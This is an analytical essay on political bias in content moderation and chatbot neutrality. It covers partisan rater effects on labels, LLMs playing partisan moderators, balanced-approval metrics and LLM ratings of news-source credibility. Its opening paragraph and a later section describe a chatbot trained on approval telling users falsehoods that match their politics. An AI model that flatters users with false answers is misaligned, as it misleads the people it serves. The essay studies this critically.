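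A user's politics may help a reward model predict which answer the user will like. If conservative raters prefer answers that play down climate change, a reward model that takes the user's politics into account will predict their choices more accurately, but it will also teach a chatbot to tell conservatives something false. Approval is a poor reason to give two people different answers to the same factual question.

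## Whose judgments become the labels

False positive rates, precision and calibration all compare a classifier's output with labels that people assigned. If those people judge one party's posts too harshly, a classifier can learn the same error and still score perfectly on all three measures.

Suppose supporters of parties A and B write 1,000 posts each, and 100 from each group break the rule. Raters catch all 200 violations, but they also label 100 harmless posts from party A's supporters as violations, perhaps because they mistake jokes for threats. A developer then trains a classifier that copies these labels exactly.

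| | A, by the labels | B, by the labels | A, in truth | B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 11.1% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Judged by the labels, the classifier has equal precision and equal error rates for both groups, and its calibration is perfect. It meets all three conditions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, which allows this when prediction is perfect. It flags A's posts twice as often as B's, but A's base rate also appears to be twice as high, which seems to explain the whole gap. In fact, half of its flags on A's posts are wrong, and it makes no mistakes about B's.

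A fair classifier would fail the same audit. If it flagged only the 200 real violations, it would seem to miss half of A's violations and none of B's. An auditor would conclude that it favored A, and a developer who corrected this would add the raters' bias to the model.

More labels from the same raters would repeat the error, so an auditor needs labels from people who don't share it. For example, supporters of both parties could judge a random sample of the flagged posts without seeing who wrote them. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the original raters leaned one way, because few datasets record their politics. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, report nothing about their raters' demographics, and only three report political leanings.

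### How raters' politics affect their labels

The best-known study of the question is *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021). The researchers had 641 Americans rate 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in African American English, and five that contained swearing but insulted nobody, such as a complaint about mosquito bites.

Raters who were more conservative gave the anti-Black posts lower ratings for racism (correlation −0.44) and found the swearing more offensive (correlation 0.17). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. So each side was stricter about different kinds of posts. If a developer replaced liberal raters with conservative ones, the classifier would probably flag fewer racist posts and more harmless swearing.

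Raters' politics also predicted their ratings only roughly. The correlation of −0.44 means that politics accounted for about a fifth of the differences between raters on the anti-Black posts. Scores on a questionnaire about racist beliefs accounted for about a third.

Sap and colleagues asked raters for their personal impressions and gave them no rule to apply. Raters who follow a detailed definition may differ less, although the researchers note that some datasets built that way still contain bias against African American English.

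The pattern was different in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful content about US elections. Raters further to the right were more likely to label posts as hate speech (a correlation of about 0.14) and slightly less likely to label them as speculation. These effects are small, but they are evidence against the assumption that liberal raters always see more hate. Which raters see more hate may depend on whom the posts attack.

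### Disagreement about facts, harm and action

Two people who label a post differently may disagree about whether it is true, how bad it is, or what a platform should do about it, and a single yes-or-no label doesn't show which.

In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) tested whether Democrats and Republicans disagree about removing content only because they disagree about what is true. In 2021 they showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two political headlines each, one that suited each party, and told them that fact-checkers had found both false. Democrats wanted to remove the headlines 69% of the time and Republicans 34%. Republicans were also more than twice as likely to call removal censorship.

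Some people believed the headlines anyway. Democrats rated 25% of the headlines that suited their own party as accurate and 11% of the others, while Republicans rated 32% and 21% as accurate. But these beliefs can't explain much of the gap. On average, Republicans believed about 8 or 9 percentage points more of the headlines than Democrats did. Even if nobody wanted to remove a headline they believed, this difference would account for at most 9 of the 35 points between the parties. Among people who agreed that a headline was false, Appel and colleagues found that Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed.

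Favoritism played a smaller part. Democrats wanted to remove 75% of the false headlines that suited Republicans and 64% of those that suited their own side, and more than half of that difference seems to come from what they believed. Republicans treated both kinds alike. Most of the gap between the parties therefore reflects a general preference about removal. Such preferences can change. The researchers cite work from about 15 years earlier in which Democrats defended free speech more strongly than Republicans. Labels based on whether people think content should be removed may therefore go out of date.

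A larger survey also found that people's own party affected whether they would remove a post. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* asked 2,564 people about posts that denied the Holocaust, climate change or an election result, or that opposed vaccination. People were more willing to remove posts with severe consequences and posts by repeat offenders. The poster's party had little or no effect on their decisions.

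Democrats and Republicans mostly agree about which hateful posts are worse. *Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) showed 3,357 people descriptions of hostile posts and varied the target, the severity, and the author's party and position. Both parties' supporters were more likely to remove posts that attacked Black or Jewish people than posts that attacked white people. Both were also more likely to act as the language moved from criticism to incitement, and neither was harsher on authors from the other party. The main exception was speech against Palestinians, which Democrats but not Republicans prioritized over speech against white people.

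The parties differed more over how much to remove. In most comparisons, Democrats were 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to remove a post. The gap reached 25 points for dehumanizing language.

If two groups rank posts in the same order of severity but differ in how bad a post must be before they flag it, a yes-or-no question exaggerates their disagreement. A developer could instead ask which of two posts is worse, which cancels out a rater's general strictness, or ask for a severity score. The developer could then choose the threshold openly as a matter of policy.

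But it won't remove all disagreement about severity. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset whose raters could call a post hate speech, offensive or neither. They disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, every rater chose either "hate speech" or "offensive", so they agreed that the post was bad but not on how bad. A majority vote turns such a split into a single label, which removes the disagreement from the data the model learns from.

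Experts also disagree on these cases. In *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026), a study of online influence operations, three experts independently judged 102 posts on the border between divisive and hateful. Agreement between pairs of experts was 0.37 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers chose the posts because they were difficult, so experts would presumably agree more often on ordinary ones. But a classifier's measured error rate on posts like these would depend heavily on which expert labeled them.

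### When a true label exists

A factual claim has a true label even if no one has established it, though the label can be hard to find. For example, a politician either signed an order on a given day or didn't. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) warn in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* that fact-checkers and scientists often disagree, and that they may share a bias when they do agree. They suggest describing the evidence more modestly, for instance by calling a claim "disputed by fact-checkers" rather than false. An auditor would then at least know what the label measures.

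A severity label can be correct only relative to a rule. If a platform bans comparing people to animals, a post that calls Republicans vermin breaks the rule, and a rater who lets it pass because it targets Republicans has made a mistake. If the rule bans "hateful" posts without defining the word, many borderline posts have no correct label. A model can instead estimate how many people in each party find such a post hateful, which does have a correct answer.

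There is no true label for what a platform should do, because the answer depends on how the platform weighs free speech against preventing harm. Once the platform has chosen a policy, a moderator can apply it wrongly, but raters' votes can't show that the policy is correct. An auditor can still use an identity swap, which doesn't require a true label, to check whether the platform treats comparable posts from both parties alike.

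*Web(er) of Hate* connects the distinction to the way datasets handle disagreement. A single label makes sense when raters apply a definition that someone else has written, but it defeats the purpose when the aim is to record a range of opinion. Yet 48 of the surveyed datasets use a simple majority vote, and nine discard the posts on which raters disagreed. Discarding those posts also makes a classifier look better in tests, because the hardest posts are gone.

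### Language models that play partisans

If a developer has raters from only one party and asks them to imagine how the other side would judge, they will probably do it badly. In the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on white people and underestimated how often they would remove attacks on Black people. Republicans greatly underestimated how often Democrats would remove antisemitic posts.

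A language model can also judge content from either political side. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* tested this with six models. Each model took a political questionnaire while playing characters from a set of 200,000 short descriptions. For each model, the researchers picked 400 characters with extreme results and had the model moderate the same content as each one.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B judged general posts with nearly the same accuracy when it played characters on the authoritarian right (78.9%) as when it played characters on the libertarian left (77.9%). But the left-libertarian characters flagged 36.7% of the posts, while the right-authoritarian characters flagged 31.5%. The published figures imply that for every 10,000 posts, the left-libertarian characters caught about 210 more hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless ones. Accuracy counts both kinds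 of mistake equally, so these changes nearly cancel out in the score, even though users would notice both.

The differences were larger on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. When Llama 3.1 70B played two characters from the same political side, the average agreement between them was 0.58, on the same scale as the three experts' agreement. For characters from opposite sides, it was 0.41. On general hate speech, average agreement was 0.88 for characters from the same side and 0.84 for those from opposite sides.

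The effect may also depend on model size. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B flagged more attacks on every political group when it played left-leaning characters than when it played right-leaning ones. For attacks on Republicans, the rates were 51% and 41%. The 70B model instead flagged more attacks on whichever side it was playing, as did Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B to a lesser degree. The dataset labels all these posts as hateful, so every post a model didn't flag counts as a miss.

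These results show that an instruction can make a model partisan without lowering its accuracy score, but not how real partisans judge. The characters were invented and deliberately extreme, and the models may have reproduced a stereotype, as people do when they guess the other party's views.

*How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (University of Queensland, 2026) reports that the researchers recommend having neutral arbiters oversee high-stakes moderation. But someone has to choose the arbiters, and Fisher, Appel and colleagues point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that even moderates hold a political position.

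### Balanced panels and separate scores

If no single rater is neutral, a developer can recruit equal numbers from each party. Suppose 80% of party B's supporters would call one of the harmless jokes from the opening example a violation, compared with 20% of party A's. In a panel with two B supporters for every A supporter, 60% of the raters would mark the joke as a violation, so a majority vote would label it one. That ratio is realistic, since the larger group that Sap and colleagues recruited had about two liberals for every conservative.

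In a balanced panel, exactly half would mark the joke. Balance removes B's advantage but leaves a tie, and the developer needs a rule for breaking it. Requiring a majority within each party would clear the joke. It would also let either party's supporters protect a real threat that they happened to find funny. (Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on X, uses a related idea by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree.)

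A panel balanced by party can still make errors that supporters of both parties share, such as misreading a dialect. Sap and colleagues therefore balanced their second study by race as well, collecting two ratings of each post from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black raters.

Another remedy is to stop merging the votes. A model could predict that 80% of one party's supporters and 20% of the other's would call a post hateful, and report both numbers. The platform would then have to decide openly what to do with posts that divide people, and an outsider could see whether the platform usually sided with the same party.

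But this takes far more data. With six raters per post, three from each party, a group's score can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and one unusual rater moves it by 33 points. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) argues that political judgment depends on combinations of political and social identity. Accounting for those combinations would divide the raters into still smaller groups.

The groups aren't uniform either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that their targets have reclaimed, stresses that attitudes to these words vary within a community. A score for "conservative raters" would similarly hide differences among conservatives. In the study by Sap and colleagues, party explained only about a fifth of the variation even on the posts where it mattered most.

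### Maximum equal approval

For chatbots, another option is to look for an answer that both sides accept. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) calls this "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a formula, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval of an answer. The first step discards any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The second step chooses the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as neutral.

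They tested the idea with 7,434 Americans and 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. Five chatbots answered questions taken from Reddit, and one of them, GPT-5.4, also wrote one-sided answers and balanced ones with a paragraph for each side. Participants rated their approval, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale.

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
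|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two sides' approval was as close to equal for Grok's default answers as for the balanced ones, but both sides liked the balanced ones more. The balanced answer scored best on the researchers' formula for 60% of issues. On average, each side's approval of it was only about 0.06 points lower than for an answer arguing that side's own case.

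Suppose a reward model simply learned its raters' average approval, as given by these figures. If it compared only the two one-sided answers, it would lean toward whichever side had more raters, even at 51% to 49%. If a balanced answer were also available, the liberal answer would win only if more than 78% of the raters were liberal, and the same holds for conservatives. Adding a balanced answer to the comparison may therefore do more to prevent a lean than recruiting a perfectly balanced panel. The calculation uses averages, though, and a balanced answer loses more approval on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer changed from their own side's case to a balanced one.

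Moderation has less room for this kind of compromise, because a post either stays up or comes down. Appel and colleagues suggest that the parties might agree more easily on milder measures, such as warning labels or showing a post to fewer people, but their experiment didn't test this.

### When one side is wrong

Rewarding equal approval from both sides can favor an error. Suppose most people on one side believe a false claim. An answer that corrects it might get an approval of 0.35 from them and 0.90 from the other side, while an answer that calls the matter disputed gets 0.60 from both. Neither answer gets higher approval from both sides, so both can be on the frontier, and the formula picks the misleading one. Fisher and colleagues similarly note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so treating the viewpoints equally could mean including misinformation.

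Some participants complained about false balance even on questions of value. One rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because there were "not two sides of this coin". This objection is weaker because many people support vouchers and no fact settles who is right.

Stray and colleagues reply that their definition is for disputes about values, such as whether the government should tax carbon, and not for questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. This deals with the clearest cases, but arguments about values also rely on facts. A balanced answer about a carbon tax could still give one of its two paragraphs to a false claim about what the tax would cost.

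A second reply is that people can approve of an answer without agreeing with it. Stray asks whether an answer represents people's views fairly, and a correction can explain why people hold a belief before saying it is mistaken. Stray also rejects the idea that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's mind, because training for that could teach it to hide good arguments or even lie. In the 2026 study, fairness ratings fell by no more than 2% on average when people saw a balanced answer instead of their own side's case. But the study covered only disputes about values, and people may rate an answer as less fair when it tells them they are wrong.

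Stray and colleagues also hypothesize that the method could discourage falsehoods, because an answer that misleads in one side's favor will lose approval on the other. This requires opponents to notice the error and to mind it enough. In the example above, the misleading answer loses 0.30 points among the people who know better, but it gains 0.25 among the others and still wins on equality.

A safer method is to check accuracy first and look for equal approval only among the answers that pass. In the example, this would rule out the answer that calls the matter disputed, and approval would decide only how to make the correction. Someone would still have to judge accuracy, with all the difficulties that Uscinski and colleagues describe. But those judges would rule only on specific claims, rather than on which party's answer is better overall, and could say when the evidence is unclear.

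## Credibility scores compared with outside ratings of news sources

Auditors of credibility scores have an advantage over auditors of hate classifiers, because outside organizations already rate thousands of news outlets. An auditor can ask a model to rate the same outlets and see where the two sets of ratings differ.

The outside ratings are lower on average for right-leaning outlets, so a model that copied them perfectly would show the same gap. The auditor therefore has to compare outlets with the same outside rating. If the model still scores the right-leaning ones lower, the outside ratings can't explain the difference.

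Researchers mostly use two rating bodies, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). NewsGuard is a company whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100, and sites that score 60 or more count as reliable. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* lists NewsGuard's nine criteria, which include not repeatedly publishing false content, correcting errors, avoiding deceptive headlines and disclosing who owns the site. MBFC is a website that rates outlets' factual accuracy and political lean.

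### Reliable outlets that models call unreliable

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six language models the homepages of 2,286 English-language outlets, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, correctly classified 85–97% of the unreliable outlets. They were less accurate on the reliable outlets, of which GPT-4o mini labeled 32% unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

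Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) had also rated 916 of the outlets. The models' agreement with MBFC was often above 90% for outlets it rated high or low in credibility, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of those it rated medium unreliable.

The researchers found that, among outlets NewsGuard considered reliable, the models called a larger share of right-leaning ones unreliable than of center or left-leaning ones.

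Overall agreement can't reveal a slant like this. The table below uses the study's totals and GPT-4o mini's 32% error rate. It assumes that the model catches 95% of unreliable outlets, and its political split is invented.

| | Right-leaning | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, according to NewsGuard | 188 | 1,000 |
| Unreliable, according to NewsGuard | 600 | 498 |
| Reliable outlets that an even-handed model calls unreliable | 60 (32%) | 320 (32%) |
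| Reliable outlets that a slanted model calls unreliable | 94 (50%) | 286 (29%) |
| Share of all outlets that the even-handed model calls unreliable | 80% | 53% |
| Share of all outlets that the slanted model calls unreliable | 84% | 51% |

Each model wrongly labels 380 reliable outlets unreliable, so their labels have the same correlation with NewsGuard's, 0.65. Most of the slanted model's 34-point gap between right-leaning and other outlets is signal, since the even-handed model has a 27-point gap. But the slanted model labels 50% of reliable right-leaning outlets unreliable, compared with 29% of other reliable outlets.

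The real finding has a weakness that this table doesn't show, which is that "reliable" covers every NewsGuard score from 60 to 100. Suppose most reliable left-leaning outlets score about 95 and most reliable right-leaning ones about 70. A model with no political slant but a stricter cut-off, say 75, would reject most of the right-leaning outlets and accept most of the left-leaning ones. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick seem strict, given how they treated outlets of medium credibility. Reliable right-leaning outlets may also have lower scores than left-leaning ones, since *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025) found that right-leaning content tends to have lower NewsGuard scores. Comparing outlets with nearly equal scores would show whether the models are politically biased or just stricter.

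The sample is also smaller than it looks. Loru and colleagues repeatedly drew 40 outlets for each combination of orientation and reliability, so that the groups would be equal in size, because the smallest group had 40. Drawing 10,000 times doesn't add any outlets to that group, and an error rate of 50% among 40 outlets has a standard error of about 8 points.

### Ratings on a continuous scale

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, avoid the problem of a cut-off. In a later version of the paper, they asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate 7,523 news sites from 0 to 1, given only each site's web address. They compared these scores with a combined rating from several groups of human experts.

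The models' ratings correlated on average at 0.50 with the experts' and 0.79 with one another's. If the models shared only what the experts also knew, their correlation with one another would be only about 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. They must therefore share other influences, probably much of the same training text, so nine models that lean the same way are much weaker evidence than nine independent raters would be.

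For 2,683 of the sites, Yang and Menczer also knew whether registered Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share links to them on Twitter. They subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating and compared the results for sites with left-leaning and right-leaning audiences.

| Role given to the model | Result across the nine models |
|---|---|
| None | Seven favored left-leaning sites; no significant lean in GPT-4 or o1-mini |
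| Democrat | Eight favored left-leaning sites |
| Independent | Four favored left-leaning sites; no significant lean in five |
| Republican | All nine favored right-leaning sites |

Each role came from a single added sentence, such as an instruction to identify as a Republican, so a developer or user could easily reverse the lean. The Independent role's ratings were closest to the experts', and the average of all three roles' ratings was about as close.

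Yang and Menczer write in their summary that all the models had a liberal bias by default, but the difference was statistically significant in only seven. For most models, they report test statistics rather than the size of the gap in rating points. With 2,683 sites split evenly, a gap of less than a tenth of a standard deviation would be significant, so some of these biases could be very small.

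Subtracting expert ratings from a model's ratings can also distort the comparison. Suppose a model has no political slant but compresses its ratings into a narrower range, giving each site 0.4 plus half its expert rating. A site that experts rate 0.9 gets 0.85, which is 0.05 too low, and a site rated 0.5 gets 0.65, which is 0.15 too high. Since right-leaning sites had lower expert ratings on average, this model would seem to favor the right. With a correlation of 0.50, some compression is likely unless the models' ratings are at least twice as spread out as the experts'. The true lean to the left may therefore be larger than Yang and Menczer measured.

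Comparing outlets with equal outside ratings, as Loru and colleagues roughly did, can make an accurate model look biased, because outside ratings contain errors. Suppose true reliability averages 0.8 among left-leaning outlets and 0.6 among right-leaning ones, and random error accounts for a fifth of the variation in ratings within each group. Among outlets rated 0.8, true reliability then averages 0.80 on the left and 0.76 on the right, so a model that scored every outlet correctly would give the right-leaning ones lower scores on average.

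Both methods found a slant against the right, though one probably understates it and the other probably overstates it. Their agreement, despite different benchmarks and definitions of "right-leaning", makes a real slant in models from 2024 and early 2025 fairly likely, but its size remains uncertain.

### Where the slant could come from

Loru and colleagues suggest that the models confuse legitimate right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites that use similar words, because extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in training text. They don't think the models have partisan preferences. When the models listed the homepage words that had shaped their ratings, "deep state" was common for outlets they rated unreliable. "Trump" and "Biden" were also common, so part of the penalty may be for political content in general.

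A model's ratings could depend more on an outlet's reputation than on its content. Given only a web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 on a common accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.86 when it saw the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 without the homepage and 0.79 with it. A model that relies on reputation will repeat any slant in how people write about an outlet.

The cause may be an outlet's popularity or genre rather than its politics. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) found that errors in predicting MBFC's ratings favored popular and US-based outlets. If right-leaning outlets in a sample are less well known, a model that scores outlets higher for being famous will underrate them. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) found that some leading models labeled genuine entertainment news fake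 much more often than genuine hard news. Rewriting the entertainment articles in a more serious style made little consistent difference. An auditor should therefore compare outlets of similar size and subject matter before concluding that the cause is political.

### A smaller test from 2026

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, tested three open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B) on 27 US and 20 German outlets. For the US outlets, the models' credibility ratings correlated with MBFC's at 0.80 to 0.84. These correlations are much higher than Yang and Menczer's 0.50, perhaps because these outlets were prominent enough to appear in national surveys.

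Some of the agreement may come from memorized ratings, which a model can reproduce without judging the outlet. GPT-OSS mentioned MBFC or AllSides, another rating site, in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama did so occasionally.

The researchers also compared the ratings with surveys of public trust. MBFC's ratings of US outlets correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust, 0.77 with Independents' and −0.47 with Republicans', though the last was not statistically significant. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may seem left-leaning because they agree with experts, whose views are closer to the left's. This could explain why a model's ratings resemble Democrats' opinions, but it can't explain the slant in the two larger studies, which examined where models disagree with the experts.

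The 2026 study didn't compare errors on equally reliable left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, so it isn't evidence for or against that slant. Its models are also well behind current ones.

### Are the outside ratings fair?

Conservative critics say the rating bodies are biased against the right. If the critics are right, the case against the models is stronger. Suppose NewsGuard rates right-leaning outlets 5 points too low, and a model rates them 5 points lower than NewsGuard does. The model's ratings are then 10 points too low. The model's slant would disappear only if the rating bodies were too generous to right-leaning outlets or too harsh on left-leaning ones.

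Like unequal flag rates, the low ratings for right-leaning outlets are not proof of bias. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) notes that these outlets fail NewsGuard's criteria more often, and cites research by Lühring and colleagues that attributes this to editorial practice rather than to the raters. *The Role of Search Engines* defends NewsGuard as one of the most detailed databases available, but a detailed database can still be biased.

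Some criteria are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a site names its owner, but deciding whether it handles "the difference between news and opinion responsibly" takes judgment. If right-leaning outlets lost points mainly on criteria that require judgment, rater bias would be a more serious possibility.

Rating bodies broadly agree with one another. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86. They combined the sets into the list that Yang and Menczer later used. Agreement is weaker for some partisan outlets, as these examples on a 0-to-1 scale show. Ad Fontes Media is another rating company, and the fact-checkers are professionals who rated 60 outlets for an earlier study.

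| Outlet | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart (right) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Common Dreams (left) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

MBFC rates Common Dreams well above Breitbart, while the fact-checkers rate it below Breitbart. A model that scored Common Dreams higher would be accurate according to MBFC's ratings but slanted to the left according to the fact-checkers' ratings. An auditor should repeat the test with several sets of ratings.

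Agreement among raters can't rule out a bias they all share, and Lin and colleagues warn that combining their ratings would preserve it. Ratings from people with different politics are better evidence. Yang and Menczer cite a 2019 experiment by Pennycook and Rand in which ordinary people's ratings differed by ideology, but the combined ratings from both sides correlated strongly with those of experts. This counts against a large partisan bias among the experts, but it is not decisive, because a combined rating can match the experts' even when one side disagrees with them. For example, in the US survey that Wenzel Neves and colleagues used, trust among the whole public correlated at 0.70 with MBFC's ratings, even though the correlation for Republicans was negative.

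### NewsGuard's dispute with US officials

The argument over NewsGuard has reached the courts. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that in late 2024, Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of leading advertising boycotts against conservative media and said it "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. NewsGuard replied that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have complained about their ratings.

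In May 2025 the FTC, chaired by Ferguson, demanded NewsGuard's records. It later approved a merger involving the advertising company Omnicom on terms that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling this unconstitutional retaliation. The FTC answered that it was conducting an antitrust investigation and that NewsGuard had misrepresented Ferguson's remarks (Foretek, 2026, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*).

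The FTC withdrew its demand in April 2026, after settling with three more advertising companies. The settlement bars those companies from steering advertisers' money according to judgments about accuracy or journalistic standards unless the advertiser asks. NewsGuard says this adds to the harm it has suffered. A federal judge denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, the appeals judges also questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm.

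The courts could decide the case without determining whether the ratings are fair, because it is about government power and harm to a business. Testing the accusation of a "free pass" would require comparing how NewsGuard applied each criterion to similar outlets on the left and right. Outsiders would have trouble publishing that comparison because NewsGuard restricts how many ratings they can print. Lin and colleagues report that they were allowed only five examples.

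### From an outlet to a single claim

Even a perfectly fair outlet rating is a poor guide to whether a particular article is true. Suppose 2% of one outlet's articles make a false central claim, compared with 10% of another's. An article from the second outlet is five times as likely to be false, but a system that rejected everything from that outlet would still be wrong 90% of the time.

Lin and colleagues point out that low-quality sites often reprint stories from better sources, such as the Associated Press. If a credibility score depends on the outlet, the same story gets a high score on one site and a low score on another. Highly rated outlets also make mistakes, and their ratings don't show which articles contain them.

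An outlet's rating works like a base rate. It is useful when nothing else is known about a claim, and should matter less once someone has checked the documents or statistics behind the claim. In research on large numbers of links, including studies of whom platforms suspend, errors about individual articles may partly cancel out, but that doesn't help someone whose accurate post gets a warning label because of the site it links to.

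An auditor can use an identity swap to test how heavily a model relies on the outlet. The auditor shows the model the same article under the names of two outlets, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, that have equal outside ratings.

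## Who gets sanctioned on social media

The best-known study of whom platforms punish also relies on ratings of news outlets. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes the study, which Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They randomly picked 9,000 users from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags on Twitter in October 2020. Half had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

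To find out whether different base rates could explain the gap, the researchers examined what each group had posted in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, the 20 most popular in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). The Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group.

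Conservatives who distrust fact-checkers could reject that comparison. To address this, the researchers collected ratings from a politically balanced sample of 970 ordinary Republicans and Democrats, and also ran the comparison with the Republicans' ratings alone, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* The Trump group shared more low-quality links by every set of ratings. The balanced sample gave fairly high ratings to some right-leaning outlets, including the New York Post and the Daily Mail, and its lowest ratings to sites such as Before It's News.

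The Republican-only ratings are strong evidence that biased raters didn't create the difference, but they can't correct for a bad choice of sites. If the list of 60 left out popular low-quality sites on the left, the researchers would have missed some of the Biden group's worst links. Choosing sites by popularity makes this less likely.

### What a neutral policy would have done

The researchers also simulated a policy that ignores politics and gives users a 1% chance of suspension each time they share a link to a low-quality site. Based on the balanced sample's ratings, the policy would have suspended 2.41 times as many users from the Trump group as from the Biden group, according to the result quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*.

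Twitter actually suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4. At the neutral ratio, it would have suspended about 10.8% of the Trump group. The simulation is not enough evidence to attribute the remaining 8.8 points to bias.

One reason is that the ratio depends on how strict the simulated policy is. A user who shares n low-quality links has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of suspension. The chance is 9.6% for a user with 10 links and 33% for a user with 40, which is 3.5 times as high. For users with 100 and 400 links, the chances are 63% and 98%, and the second is about 1.5 times as high because the chance approaches 100%. A more lenient policy would therefore have produced a ratio above 2.41 from the same links.

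Twitter also suspended people for reasons other than links. The researchers estimated that the Trump group's accounts were more likely to be bots. The nine months included the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, so Twitter may have suspended some accounts for incitement.

The study's main weakness is that nobody outside Twitter knows why it suspended any particular account. The researchers showed that a neutral policy could have produced a large gap, but not that Twitter's policy was neutral. Mosleh acknowledges that the analysis doesn't rule out bias. Techdirt, a technology blog that has long rejected claims of anti-conservative bias, concludes, however, that sharing nonsense was the deciding factor. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) reproduces a chart caption that makes a more careful claim, only that political orientation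 is "not a unique predictor" of suspension. Because supporting Trump and sharing low-quality links were correlated, either can predict suspension, regardless of which one moderators acted on.

Bias could also have favored Trump supporters. Techdirt argues that platforms loosened their rules for them to avoid looking biased. If so, the Trump group's suspension rate would have been even higher under equal enforcement. To test either claim, an auditor would need Twitter's reason for each suspension and a sample of similar violations that Twitter left unpunished.

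The pattern may not hold at other times. Reason points out that Trump's supporters had an obvious motive to share claims of a stolen election in 2020, while Democrats probably shared more dubious explanations for Hillary Clinton's defeat after 2016. The researchers did find similar differences in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, including a survey experiment in 16 countries. But they warn that people who share news online are not typical of their party's voters.

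They also defend the unequal result, arguing that reducing misinformation is a legitimate goal even if it affects one side more. US law doesn't protect people from discrimination by political orientation. But their defense depends on whether the rule is worth having, and Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether to remove content even when both consider it false.

### How Community Notes looks for agreement

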